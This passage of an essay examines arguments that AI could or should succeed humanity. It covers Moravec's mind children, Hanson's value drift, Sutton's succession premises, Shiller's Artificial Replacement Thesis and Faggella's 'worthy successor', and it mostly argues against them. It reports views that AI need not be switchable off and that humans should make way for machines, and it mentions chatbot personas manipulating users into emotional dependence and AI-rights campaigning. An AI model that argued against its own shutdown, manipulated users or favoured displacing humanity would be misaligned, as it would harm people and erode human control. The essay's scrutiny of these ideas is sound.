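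Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how very stable institutions could preserve badly chosen values for an immensely long time, but also how humane values may need some stability to survive. Handing the hard moral choices to AI would not remove this tension. Forethought has also examined that idea, and the concerns it discusses include lock-in, power grabs, and moral truths so alien that people might not recognise them.

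Later people's approval is weak evidence that a change in values was good, even though they know more. Bostrom's tireless workers would also approve of what they had become, because competition had removed every mind that missed music. If later approval is too easy to get, and earlier disapproval would have stopped the abolitionists' cause, the best remaining test is how the change came about. An abolitionist could have been persuaded, step by step, that the equal worth of all people implies the right to marry across races. He might have hated the conclusion, but he would have recognised the reasons. Bostrom's musician could be given no such argument for ceasing to care about music, only the reason that she would work faster.

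The test stops working when the chain of reasons grows too long for the first person to follow. Yudkowsky could imagine turning the world over to a volition he did not understand, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so.

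## Artificial minds as humanity's descendants

Some writers on the singularity think humanity could survive in its machines, even if no individual person lasts, because the machines came from us. They feel about AI as many parents feel about their children. Few parents expect their children to keep all of their values or to justify every change of mind to them, but many still feel that something of themselves will go on in the children.

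### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec gave this idea its usual name in *Mind Children* (1988). The book also describes his robot surgeon, but its main forecast does not require anyone to upload. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Life continues by passing on information, and for most of its history genes carried nearly all of it.
2. Humans also pass on culture, such as languages, tools and science. Culture changes much faster than genes, and it accounts for most of the difference between us and our Stone Age ancestors.
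3. Culture still needs human beings to maintain it, but machines do more of this work every year.
4. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need us.
5. The machines will then be the heirs of human culture, and they will carry it further than we could.

Moravec took his model from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. Organic molecules at first aided the crystals, but they were better at copying information and eventually did so without the clay. The theory remains speculative, but it illustrates the future Moravec had in mind for humans, in which artificial minds take over our inheritance and we are no longer needed to carry it on.

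He is right that culture holds more information than genes. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take up roughly as much space as 750 books in plain text, and a large library has millions of books. But genes supply much of what people care about, and books mostly describe it. A baby, for example, cries for company before it has learned anything from books. A descendant that inherited only the library could therefore know everything people ever wrote about loneliness without ever feeling lonely.

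Moravec openly acknowledged the darker side of this prospect. His preface, quoted in Krüger (2021), *"The Singularity is near!"*, describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which presents the machines as both humanity's offspring and its usurpers. Krüger distinguishes this outlook from transhumanism because Moravec expects robots rather than enhanced people to carry progress forward, with immortality for people as a welcome side effect. Krüger groups Kurzweil with Moravec, which Kurzweil would presumably dispute, since he expects people to merge with the machines.

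In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by about 2040. Automated companies would then do all the work, and taxes on them would support everyone in a comfortable retirement, at least for a while. He advised people to give the machines every advantage and to bow out when they had nothing left to contribute.

This advice assumes that humanity is old. A woman of ninety has to leave her house to somebody because she will die soon. Humanity has no such natural lifespan, since new people replace those who die, and Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Moravec could answer that the planet won't last for ever and that machines would cope better elsewhere. That gives humanity a reason to want hardy descendants eventually, but it hardly justifies retiring this century.

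### Hanson on values that drift anyway

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. People worry that machines will end up with alien values, but he expects the same of our biological descendants. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Human values have changed enormously over the past few thousand years.
2. Technology and the economy now change faster than they used to, and values change with them.
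3. Even without AI, our distant descendants will therefore probably have values that we would dislike.
4. Most people accept this, and don't think that the present generation should control its remote descendants to prevent it.
5. AI will also start with much of our culture, because people build it, and will then drift away.
6. AI therefore differs from our other descendants only in how far and how fast it drifts.

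The weak point in Hanson's argument is its comparison between drift in human values and drift in machine values. Human values drift within limits because each generation is born with much the same body and brain as the one before. Roman parents and modern parents disagree about slavery and the gods, but both grieve when a child dies. Nothing obvious limits drift in a machine's values in this way. Hanson could reply that genetic engineering will weaken these limits in people too, but that reply would make his argument better suited to the far future than to the next few centuries.

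The speed of change also matters. Someone born in 1800 who would have hated the year 2000 never had to live in it. If AI fits two centuries of change into a decade, people who never agreed to the new values will have to live under them. As Hanson says, this differs from past change only in degree, but a difference of degree can be enough to make change harmful.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes descendants that fall between biological children and machines built from scratch. These "ems", short for emulations, are uploads. Hanson assumes that competing firms copy whichever minds work best, so most ems are copies of perhaps a thousand people or fewer. In his scenario, a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as we do, and the economy doubles roughly every month. Biological humans have lost their jobs and live on their investments.

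Ems start out as copies of complete human minds, so they resemble us far more than a robot would. Most of us would not be their ancestors, though, because a thousand originals would be only one in eight million of the people now alive. Their civilisation might also soon become foreign to us. Hanson suggests that their age may last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. If values drift with experienced time, a retired human could see as much change in a year as separates us from the Norman Conquest.

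### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the best-known living advocate of accepting succession. He helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward, and won the Turing Award in 2025. In July 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Succession". According to Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, Sutton expected people to create machines that would surpass us and then succeed us as the main force for progress. He thought a carefully managed transition could give our species a "comfortable retirement", as Moravec had hoped.

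Sutton set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession is inevitable, and Patel accepted all four premises. However, inevitability is a high standard. If each premise independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66 per cent.

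Countries can sometimes stop a technology without a world government. Countries that agreed on very little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to stop, because it promises far more money and power than a refrigerant does, and a ban would have to hold indefinitely. Sutton may well be right that no ban would last, but he needs to argue for it from the rewards of cheating, not just from disagreement about how to run the world.

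Sutton's premise about power is the most doubtful. Some of the cleverest people of their generation built the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided how to use it. Sutton remarks that most people have no influence over who controls such weapons, which suggests that power depends on much besides intelligence. The premise is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is very large. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but their future depends on our decisions. Even then, how a superintelligence uses its ability depends on its goals, or on those of whoever owns it.

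The four premises also don't show that machines will replace people, because Sutton predicts succession either to AI or to humans whose abilities AI has extended. Kurzweil's Molly would count as a successor, and so might a group of people who kept control of very capable machines.

### Whether to welcome it

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. He was gentler with Patel and encouraged people to think positively. He considers building a mind a triumph of science because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years. He also sees it as a stage in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now designing minds.

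None of this follows from the forecast. Doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies. The history of the universe adds little support, since a later stage is not necessarily better, and a dead planet might well follow a living one. Sutton also admits that succession could go well or badly. If so, people have an outcome to influence, and it makes sense to resist the bad versions even if some form of succession is certain.

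Patel objected that kinship doesn't settle whether we should hand over power. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that we would not be comfortable if we learned that future generations would be Nazis. Sutton replied that attitudes to change depend on how good the present seems, and that he thinks the present is pretty bad. Patel answered that someone who wanted change in Russia under the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind, since the Bolshevik revolution was also a change.

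Sutton also warned against a feeling of entitlement. He thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go our way, and would prefer people to pursue their own local goals, such as caring for their families. But local goals depend on what happens elsewhere. A farmer who wants only to leave her land to her son has a stake in who controls the region's water, and she can say so without trying to control the whole future.

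In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, he compared AI to a child and, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, asked whether you would want a button that could turn your child off for doing something wrong. Most parents would be horrified. But a child starts out weak, grows up over many years among people who can correct her, and never becomes able to overpower everyone else. Parents also try hard to influence how their children turn out. Patel suggested doing the same with AI by giving it something like integrity, so that it is honest and refuses to do harm. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this has never stopped anyone from giving their children a good education.

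The Journal also asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives part of his answer, that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". His opponents can agree with him about DNA, because they want to save people, and a stored copy of a dead person's genome would do little to comfort her relatives.

According to Slashdot's excerpt, he also asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people once it is smarter. In 2026 he and the journalist Sigal Samuel discussed whether the less intelligent should accept losing. In May of that year, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* called for a "new humanism" before the successionists win. Greater intelligence does not entitle anyone to other people's property. A brilliant man may not take his slower neighbour's house, even if he would make better use of it. If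 he beats her at chess, she should accept the loss, but only because she agreed to play.

Two of Sutton's remarks support the people who want to resist succession. He told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed. A succession that most of humanity opposed would fail that test. He also predicted that digital minds will worry about corruption. If an AI sent a copy of itself to study Indonesia and later tried to merge with it, the copy's hidden goals could take over the original. Sutton thinks the original would be right to be careful. Humanity's caution about its own creations seems reasonable for the same reason.

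### The same forecast as hope and as loss

Patel accepted Sutton's forecast but not his attitude to it, which seems to be an unusual kind of disagreement about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where each pair's reasoning diverged. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or claims about causes, and only about 11 per cent concerned values.

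The researchers grouped some of the arguments under the question of whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They found 20 optimistic chains of reasoning and 16 pessimistic ones. The most common optimistic argument, which appeared in six chains, was that superintelligence would save people from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument, which appeared in seven, was that AI would make humans obsolete and become the successor species.

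Speakers on both sides forecast that machines can outlast fragile biological humans because machines can hibernate and repair themselves. Four speakers presented this as hopeful, because machines could carry life from Earth, and a human legacy, to other planets even if biological humans died, while two presented it as a loss, because biological intelligence would turn out to have been a brief phase. The two groups seem to expect much the same events but disagree about whether the machines would be our heirs.

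These counts are small, and they show how often guests made an argument, not how good it was. Podcast guests are also not a random sample. The extraction looks reliable, since two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but Koçak and colleagues sorted the stories under questions by hand, using their own judgement.

### What makes someone a descendant

Whether machines could be humanity's heirs depends on what descent requires. Four conditions seem relevant: the machines came from us, they resemble us, care connects the generations, and the people whose line they continue agreed to it.

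| | Origin | Resemblance | Care | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological child | Parents' genes and upbringing | Partial | Usually strong | Parents usually choose to have the child |
| Adopted child | Upbringing | Partial, mostly learned | Usually strong | Adoptive parents choose |
| Upload | One person's brain | Very close | Depends on family and friends | That person can choose |
| Model trained on human text | Human writing and engineers' work | Close in language, uncertain elsewhere | Little so far | Most of the writers were never asked |

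Adoption shows that descent doesn't require genes, so lacking them doesn't disqualify a machine. Descent doesn't require resemblance either, since a son who shares none of his mother's tastes is still her son. Nor would resembling her make a stranger her son. But a mother who hopes to survive *in* her son does need him to resemble her in some way, because otherwise nothing of her continues except the fact that she once had him. A successor could therefore be humanity's child without humanity surviving in it.

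An upload, by contrast, resembles the original so closely that "descendant" is hardly the right word. A woman who woke in a new body, remembering her own wedding, would be puzzled to be called her own daughter. If uploading preserves the person, people survive as themselves and the comparison with children is unnecessary. If it only makes a copy, they leave behind something like an identical twin, who has their memories but may not have a child's obligations to them.

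Models trained on text are the most important case at present. At a 2025 symposium on "worthy successors" to humanity, one claim was that the human spirit lives on in AI's training data. The claim has some merit, because a language model absorbs an enormous range of human jokes, arguments and consolations and can use them in new situations, which no library can do. But most people who ever lived wrote nothing down, so their spirit is present only where somebody else described it. The data also contain plenty of cruelty, and companies train their models further to choose which parts of this inheritance appear in the models' output.

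Sutton's own research programme counts against the claim. In his abstract for *The future of AI*, Sutton predicts that AI will stop relying on human data and learn from its own experience, which he expects to be much more powerful. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He reminded Patel that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, improved on its predecessor by using no human knowledge. It learned Go without drawing on the centuries of games that people had played. If Sutton succeeds, the AI successors he envisions will contain very little of the human spirit that the symposium's audience heard about.

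He also says that we are leaving the age of replication for an age of design. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but AIs will design other AIs and may not replicate at all. Children take after their parents largely because reproduction copies so much. Since a designer keeps only what she has a reason to keep, after a few rounds of AIs designing AIs, the results would resemble us only in ways that earlier AIs had chosen to keep.

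Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them or to be horrified. Adoption shows that a choice can create a family. But adoptive parents choose for their own household and take on years of duties. A research group that declares its software to be humanity's child is making that choice for eight billion other people.

### Evolving and being pushed aside

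Opponents of succession can accept that AI came from us and still object to it. They argue that evolving into a new kind of being is different from building one that takes our place. They do not object to apes evolving into humans, because each generation raised the next and newcomers never pushed anybody aside. But suppose that chimpanzees had kept llamas for meat, and that the llamas became clever and kind, painlessly sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. On this view, the chimpanzees would have been robbed of their future, even though their own farming caused all this and the llamas might run the world better.

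People who argue this way usually compare humanity to a family. A man who loves his sisters would not let anyone replace them with smarter, happier strangers, and he does not need a theory of value to justify this. Critics reply that evolution also gave us a wish to hurt our rivals, which we rightly overrule, so an inborn preference proves nothing. This is true, but people who think carefully about these feelings generally want to keep their love for their families, while few want to keep their spite.

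The distinction is less clear in real history. When Patel asked about future generations of humans, Sutton wondered whether we might be like the Neanderthals who gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. In fact, the Neanderthals were a separate branch of the human family. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after our species had spread into their lands and interbred with them. Most people outside Africa still get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. So a group can have living descendants, as the Neanderthals do, and still be replaced and lose nearly everything.

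Gradual merger is a harder test because Molly's artificial neurons are also made by people. If she adds them herself over several decades and her old desires continue to guide her, she has evolved in the sense that the objectors accept. Displacement can also be slow, so slowness alone does not distinguish it from merger. Suppose that people come to prefer artificial company and each generation is half the size of the last. After 33 generations, or a little over 800 years, eight billion people would dwindle to fewer than one. No one dies early or is forced to do anything, but the machines left at the end did not grow out of those people's lives.

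Now suppose couples raise artificial children instead. The children grow up with cousins, quarrel with their parents, bury them, and raise children of their own. After 800 years there are again no biological humans. This is much closer to adoption than to the story of the llamas, even though no human brain or gene has survived. The deciding factor seems to be whether the new beings come out of people's own lives and choices, which neither gradual change nor a biological body guarantees.

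Choices can also be less free than they look. Molly feared the pressure to merge. If unenhanced people can no longer earn a living, her neighbour may agree to every implant because he would otherwise lose his home. Merger would then displace him, even if Molly had the same operations and grew through them.

Rapid evolution need not in itself worry the objectors. One of them imagines a family living and evolving inside a computer for thousands of generations at enormous speed, after which their remote descendants come out to repopulate the world. This might be acceptable if everyone along the way had a full and equally real life, because parents value their children for their own sake and not just as a means to grandchildren. Moravec's advice to bow out when we can no longer contribute fails this condition, because it makes the value of people now alive depend on what they add to their successors.

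## Whether a better successor ought to replace humanity

Machines might have a claim to humanity's place even if nobody thinks of them as humanity's children. Some people think the future should go to the best candidate, just as a hospital should hire the best surgeon it can find, whether or not she is related to the last one. They wouldn't mind whether the successor had learned from human writing or come from another star, as long as its existence would be better than ours.

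### Page's charge against Musk

The best-known quarrel about this happened at Elon Musk's birthday party in California in July 2015. According to Musk and other guests, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that humanity would then be doomed. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who looks down on a form of life because it runs on silicon instead of carbon. Musk says the argument helped end their friendship and persuade him to co-found OpenAI later that year. Page has said almost nothing about it in public, so his view is known mainly from people who disagreed with it.

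Others in the AI industry share his view. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the author David A. Price calls them "cheerful apocalyptics" because they seem fairly content for machines to subjugate or replace us.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970 in the debate about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's rule is that equal interests deserve equal consideration, so a pig's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a person. If a machine can suffer, the rule covers it too, and Musk would be wrong to ignore its suffering because of what it is made of.

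But equal consideration doesn't require any group to give up its place to another. A woman who gives up racism stops discounting the interests of people of other races, but she doesn't conclude that her own family should make way for a healthier one. To argue from his charge to replacement, Page would need the further premise that when two groups want the same resources, the group that would live better should have them.

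### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, supplied that premise in a paper for the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love and write novels about self-doubt.
2. The builders will be able to leave out many human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. We have these defects because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to survive, even when it made them miserable.
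3. Artificial creatures could therefore live much better lives than ours, and use resources more efficiently.
4. Resources are finite, so whatever humans use is unavailable to these creatures.
5. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even when it changes which beings will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
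6. Humanity could die out gradually without much cost to anyone alive at the time.
7. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and give them our resources. This is his Artificial Replacement Thesis.

The argument's moral conclusion depends mostly on the principle in the fifth step. Shiller defends that principle by starting from a more widely accepted one, that we should not make ourselves better off if future generations would lose far more as a result. Even this is harder to justify than it looks. If a government keeps burning coal, the policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been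 born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Most people conclude that the policy is wrong anyway, although it harms no particular person.

Shiller then argues that anyone who forbids making the future worse must also favour making it better. He is highly suspicious of the distinction between *doing* harm by burning the coal and only *allowing* people to live less well by declining to build a utopia. Saying that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but optional to raise it doesn't help if every policy brings different people into existence. In that case nobody's well-being goes up or down, and we can only choose between a future with more well-being and a future with less. He adds that nearly every important policy does some harm in the distant future, so if harms counted and benefits didn't, almost nothing would be permissible.

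This is a strong case for caring about the quality of future lives but a weaker one for replacement, because part of the dispute is whether machines are a future generation of ours. Shiller compares his principle to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's, which holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason why the best child should not be made of silicon. But Savulescu's principle guides couples who are going to have a child, and does not tell them to remain childless so that a happier family can take their place.

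Shiller's thesis is milder than its name suggests. He rules out force and suicide, and he would let people keep having children if they chose. He describes replacement as "the good and decent thing for us to do" but leaves open whether it would be obligatory. Humanity would shrink over generations, and the last people would have one another and their artificial progeny for company.

That company matters to the argument because extinction might otherwise harm the living a great deal. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do, such as cancer research or writing novels, would lose its point for them if they learned that nobody would live after them. He called the lives of those who come after us the collective afterlife. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings with some human-like qualities could provide such an afterlife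 and so make our own lives more meaningful. If he is right, the last generation might find its work worthwhile, which supports Shiller's sixth step. But Danaher's argument is for adding artificial offspring to the world, and people who had them could still have human children.

Shiller's two promises, that humanity will go extinct and that nobody will be forced, are also hard to keep together. Suppose that 99 per cent of ten billion people decide to have no children, and the descendants of the remaining 100 million increase by 1 per cent a year. In about 460 years there are ten billion people again, most of them raised by parents who thought humanity should continue. Voluntary extinction requires almost everyone to agree in every generation, and natural selection favours those who don't, so either some people survive or somebody eventually has to stop them from having children.

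### Flaws, repairs and token humans

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that human flaws make life better, perhaps because an achievement is worth more when it was difficult. He accepts that this is sometimes true but thinks it very unlikely that we have the ideal amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that solvency will mean more later. If some flaws are valuable, designers could give them to artificial creatures, which might have gambling problems or usually fail to find love because of their own insecurities.

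Others object that we could fix our defects instead of replacing ourselves. Shiller replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that designing new minds will probably be simpler than perfecting old ones. Shiller adds that even perfected humans would need food, land and space, while artificial creatures might use the same resources much more efficiently. This last claim is a guess about engineering, since a human brain runs on about twenty watts and nobody knows how much power a machine with an equally rich inner life would need.

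His third opponent values humans for the diversity they add to the world, as we value gorillas and blue whales. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, who mostly share the same build and interests. He would allow a token number of humans to live in small communities if their existence had some special value. This is a larger concession than he suggests, because humanity would then survive, though much as Molly feared, as something that more important beings had decided to keep.

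In a footnote, Shiller goes further and calls it about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much and optimal beings could use the space. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject his premises. Shiller invites them to read the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its assumptions by deriving something unacceptable from them, so long as they say which assumption is false. He suggests three candidates: that we can make artificial minds and know that we have succeeded, that everything valuable in us can be replaced, and that we owe a good deal to future generations.

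### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, thinks the people who build advanced AI should aim for a mind whose power and wisdom would make you "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He doesn't ask people to give way to a machine just because it enjoys itself. He was discussing what would make a successor "worthy" by May 2024, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024).

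In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco. Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, reported that it took place in a $30 million mansion and that the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion. Faggella said that the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it. About 100 people attended, according to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella had told the Wired reporter that the event would be about a "posthuman transition" and not "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Many people think AI should be such a tool. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" the former congressman Brad Carson says at the start of the 2026 Vox article.

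Wired reported that Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis. Biologists coined this word, which means self-making, for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Faggella uses it for a mind's ability to keep evolving and generate new kinds of experience. Requiring consciousness excludes a planning system that feels nothing, however well it governs. Requiring autopoiesis would also exclude Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, which replays one perfect experience for ever.

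The successor Faggella has in mind would expand what he calls "potentia", a term he takes from Spinoza. It covers all the powers by which living things persist and act on the world. Humans have more of these powers than worms do, and Faggella expects that a successor could exceed humans by at least as wide a margin. He considers human love and happiness a small part of what is possible, and he dismisses the hope of keeping human-like beings in charge permanently as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

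L Rudolf L suspects that "potentia" avoids refutation only because it is vague. People who look for a single source of value often choose a scientific term, and each one gives bad results when maximised. By one standard measure, complexity is greatest in a string of random digits. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is greatest in a thin cloud of gas, and its opposite is greatest when everything is frozen. Potentia is a new word with no formula, so nobody can work out what its maximum would look like.

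One reader answered that potentia means life growing more complex in a way that respects individual people, and was never meant as a quantity to maximise. He thinks we should ask what kind of process ought to shape the future before asking whether humans or AIs should run it. This reading is more attractive, but it no longer implies that humanity should step aside. In *Joe Carlsmith*, Faggella describes his guest's even milder reading, which most opponents of succession could welcome. Carlsmith would be glad to see a wiser civilisation succeed ours, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly.

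The definition is a problem for the stronger reading because it depends on what "you" would gladly prefer. Page and Musk might disagree about the same machine. A machine could also pass the test by persuading people to prefer it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that some characters people drew out of the chatbot GPT-4o already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to manipulate people more skilfully. To rule this out, Faggella would need to require that people prefer the successor for good reasons, but the test would then rest on those reasons, and the preference would add little.

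Kulveit also complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be good, but act on the bolder claim that the forms we are likely to get if nobody prevents them would be good. Faggella makes this mistake inconsistently, if at all. He has called the present race to build AGI reckless, and he discussed which kinds of succession to avoid when Wright (2026) interviewed him in *AI After Us*. His conditions are demanding enough that accepting them could be a reason to slow down.

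### Half of one per cent

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the case for replacement can look. Suppose the planet's resources could support either ten billion people, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, or a trillion AIs. Each AI has a welfare of 20 if the AIs are conscious and 0 if they are not, since nothing is good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. Let *p* be the chance that they are conscious.

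The human world contains 10 billion people with 10 units of welfare each, or 100 billion units in total. The AI world contains 1 trillion AIs with 20 units each, or 20 trillion in total, but only if the AIs are conscious. If the probability that they are conscious is *p*, the AI world's expected total is *p* × 20 trillion units. Anyone who chooses by expected total welfare should therefore replace humanity if *p* is greater than 0.5%.

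If the successor has a 1 per cent chance of being able to feel, replacing humanity has twice the expected welfare of keeping it, but also a 99 per cent chance of leaving a world in which nobody feels anything. Expected value is a sensible guide for an insurer who takes thousands of similar risks, because the losses and gains even out, but humanity could take this gamble only once.

The answer depends on the theory of what makes one population better than another. On the average view, the better world is the one with the better average life. The number of AIs then does not matter, which removes most of their advantage. If an unconscious world counts as 0, the AI world's expected average is *p* × 20. This exceeds the human average of 10 only when *p* is above 50 per cent, a hundred times the earlier threshold.

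On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Not building the trillion AIs would deprive nobody, so their possible welfare gives no reason to create them, whether *p* is 1 per cent or 100. Replacement is worthwhile only if people who exist anyway would gain from it. This removes Shiller's reason for replacing humanity, but it also removes one reason for preserving it, because if everyone stopped having children, the great-grandchildren who never existed would not be deprived either. The view still gives reasons to protect living people and whatever they care about, which for most of them includes children.

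Shiller considers it extreme to think that we owe little to future generations, and says few philosophers hold that view. But people can reject his conclusion without accepting it. They can hold that whoever comes to exist should have a good life and that nobody should create miserable beings, while denying that we have a reason to create new beings just because their lives would be good.

So far nobody in the example has died early. Suppose instead that the change involved killing all ten billion people, and that their deaths count as the loss of ten billion whole lives, another 100 billion units. On the total view, the threshold rises only from 0.5 per cent to 1 per cent. If the machines were certainly conscious, the killing would cancel one two-hundredth of the benefit. Many people would conclude that the calculation leaves out something more important than anything in it. Even a large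 benefit to strangers does not usually override a person's right not to be killed. A surgeon, for example, may not take one healthy patient's organs to save five others.

Consent matters in a similar way. People are entitled to choose artificial children, but a company has no right to impose that choice on them just because its models have higher welfare, whatever the value of *p*. Shiller also opposes forced replacement, so he disagrees with the defenders of rights only about what people should want when nobody is forcing them.

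### Not knowing whether anyone is there

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, has criticised successionists for relying on hidden assumptions, and this example contains several. It measures the welfare of people and machines on one scale, and it leaves out the possibility that machines could suffer. Suppose a conscious AI is as likely to have a welfare of −20 as of 20. The expected total is then zero at every value of *p*, and the human world is better even if the machines are certainly conscious. Anyone using the calculation therefore has to know that the machines would be happy as well as conscious.

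Shiller calls doubt about this "a very reasonable stance", especially for people who think we could never find out. But he warns them that the doubt doesn't settle the moral question, since better theories of the mind might one day remove it. He is right that anyone who objects only because of the uncertainty should be ready to change their mind if it is resolved. Until then, the uncertainty matters a great deal, for two reasons that even a total utilitarian should accept.

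If Earth can support a successor for 500 million years, delaying it by a century to study consciousness would lose only one five-millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting the successor right by even a thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that a utilitarian should care far more about settling space safely than about settling it soon.

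Keeping some people also takes few resources. In the example, each person uses the resources of a hundred AIs, so ten million people would displace a billion machines, a thousandth of the total. If the machines turned out not to be conscious, those ten million would be the only ones left to whom anything mattered, and their descendants might fill the world again. Shiller's token communities make more sense as insurance than as a contribution to diversity. They would work as insurance only if the humans could discover the mistake and still had the power to correct it, so people could not hand over all control.

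### Which side are you on?

Even if we knew that the machines were conscious, happy and better than we are, some philosophers would deny that this gives us a reason to let them replace us. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for our own kind in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He thought that humans have no importance from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. But they are still important to humans, and he saw no other source for their importance.

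He considered the comparison between favouring humans and racism and found a difference. When people say they helped a stranger because he was a human being, everyone understands the reason. Racists, in his view, seldom rely on race alone as a reason and usually add false claims about the other group's intelligence or honesty, whereas a person who favours humans needs no false claims.

Williams then imagined that benevolent, fair and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth. They know our history well, and they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. A human who believes in judging everything impartially might have to agree with them. Williams thought the right question to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?"

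Singer replied that people who regard doubt as treason have asked this question before, usually in wartime or ethnic conflicts, and that loyalty is no excuse if the other side is in the right. Shiller similarly argues that attachment to our own existence resembles well-known biases in favour of our own sex or race, and that a fair judge would set it aside.

Singer's reply works against people who would use Williams to justify cruelty. If humans could prosper only by torturing the aliens, "we are human" would be a poor defence. But Williams's humans only decline to disappear, and most of us allow people to refuse even very beneficial sacrifices. A man who won't give up his heart to save two patients isn't claiming to be worth more than both of them. Williams gives humans permission to stay, but he doesn't show that a universe with them in it would be better, and he would have doubted that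 the comparison makes sense.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, also doubts it. She holds that morality belongs to a form of life. Human beings are fragile, born helpless and dependent on one another, and their ideas about kindness, courage and fairness come from living that way. If this is right, nobody can rank humans against machines by a standard of "better" that is independent of any kind of creature. A machine that never aged or needed anyone might be excellent as a machine, but it wouldn't be a better version of what humans are trying to be.

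This threatens the third step of Shiller's argument, where he compares human and artificial lives. He could answer that people often judge forms of life they don't share. Nearly everyone thinks a hen in a crowded cage has a bad life and a hen in a meadow has a better one. That comparison is between two hens, however, and it is much less clear whether a happy hen's life is better or worse than a happy octopus's. Pain may be bad in any creature, but Vallor's doubt is harder to dismiss for most of what makes a human life good, such as friendship or learning an instrument.

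### Plastic trees and better forests

L Rudolf L presents the same doubt as a story. A man walking in the woods meets a Forest Successionist, who tells him that something far more forest-like is possible. The man says that he likes real plants. Asked what he likes about them, he says that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The successionist offers plastic plants and drones with more of every quality on the list, and accuses him of robbing future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". The man's list was honest, but he never agreed that it covered everything he cared about. L Rudolf L thinks that people make the successionist's mistake when they try to specify happiness or love and then maximize what they specified.

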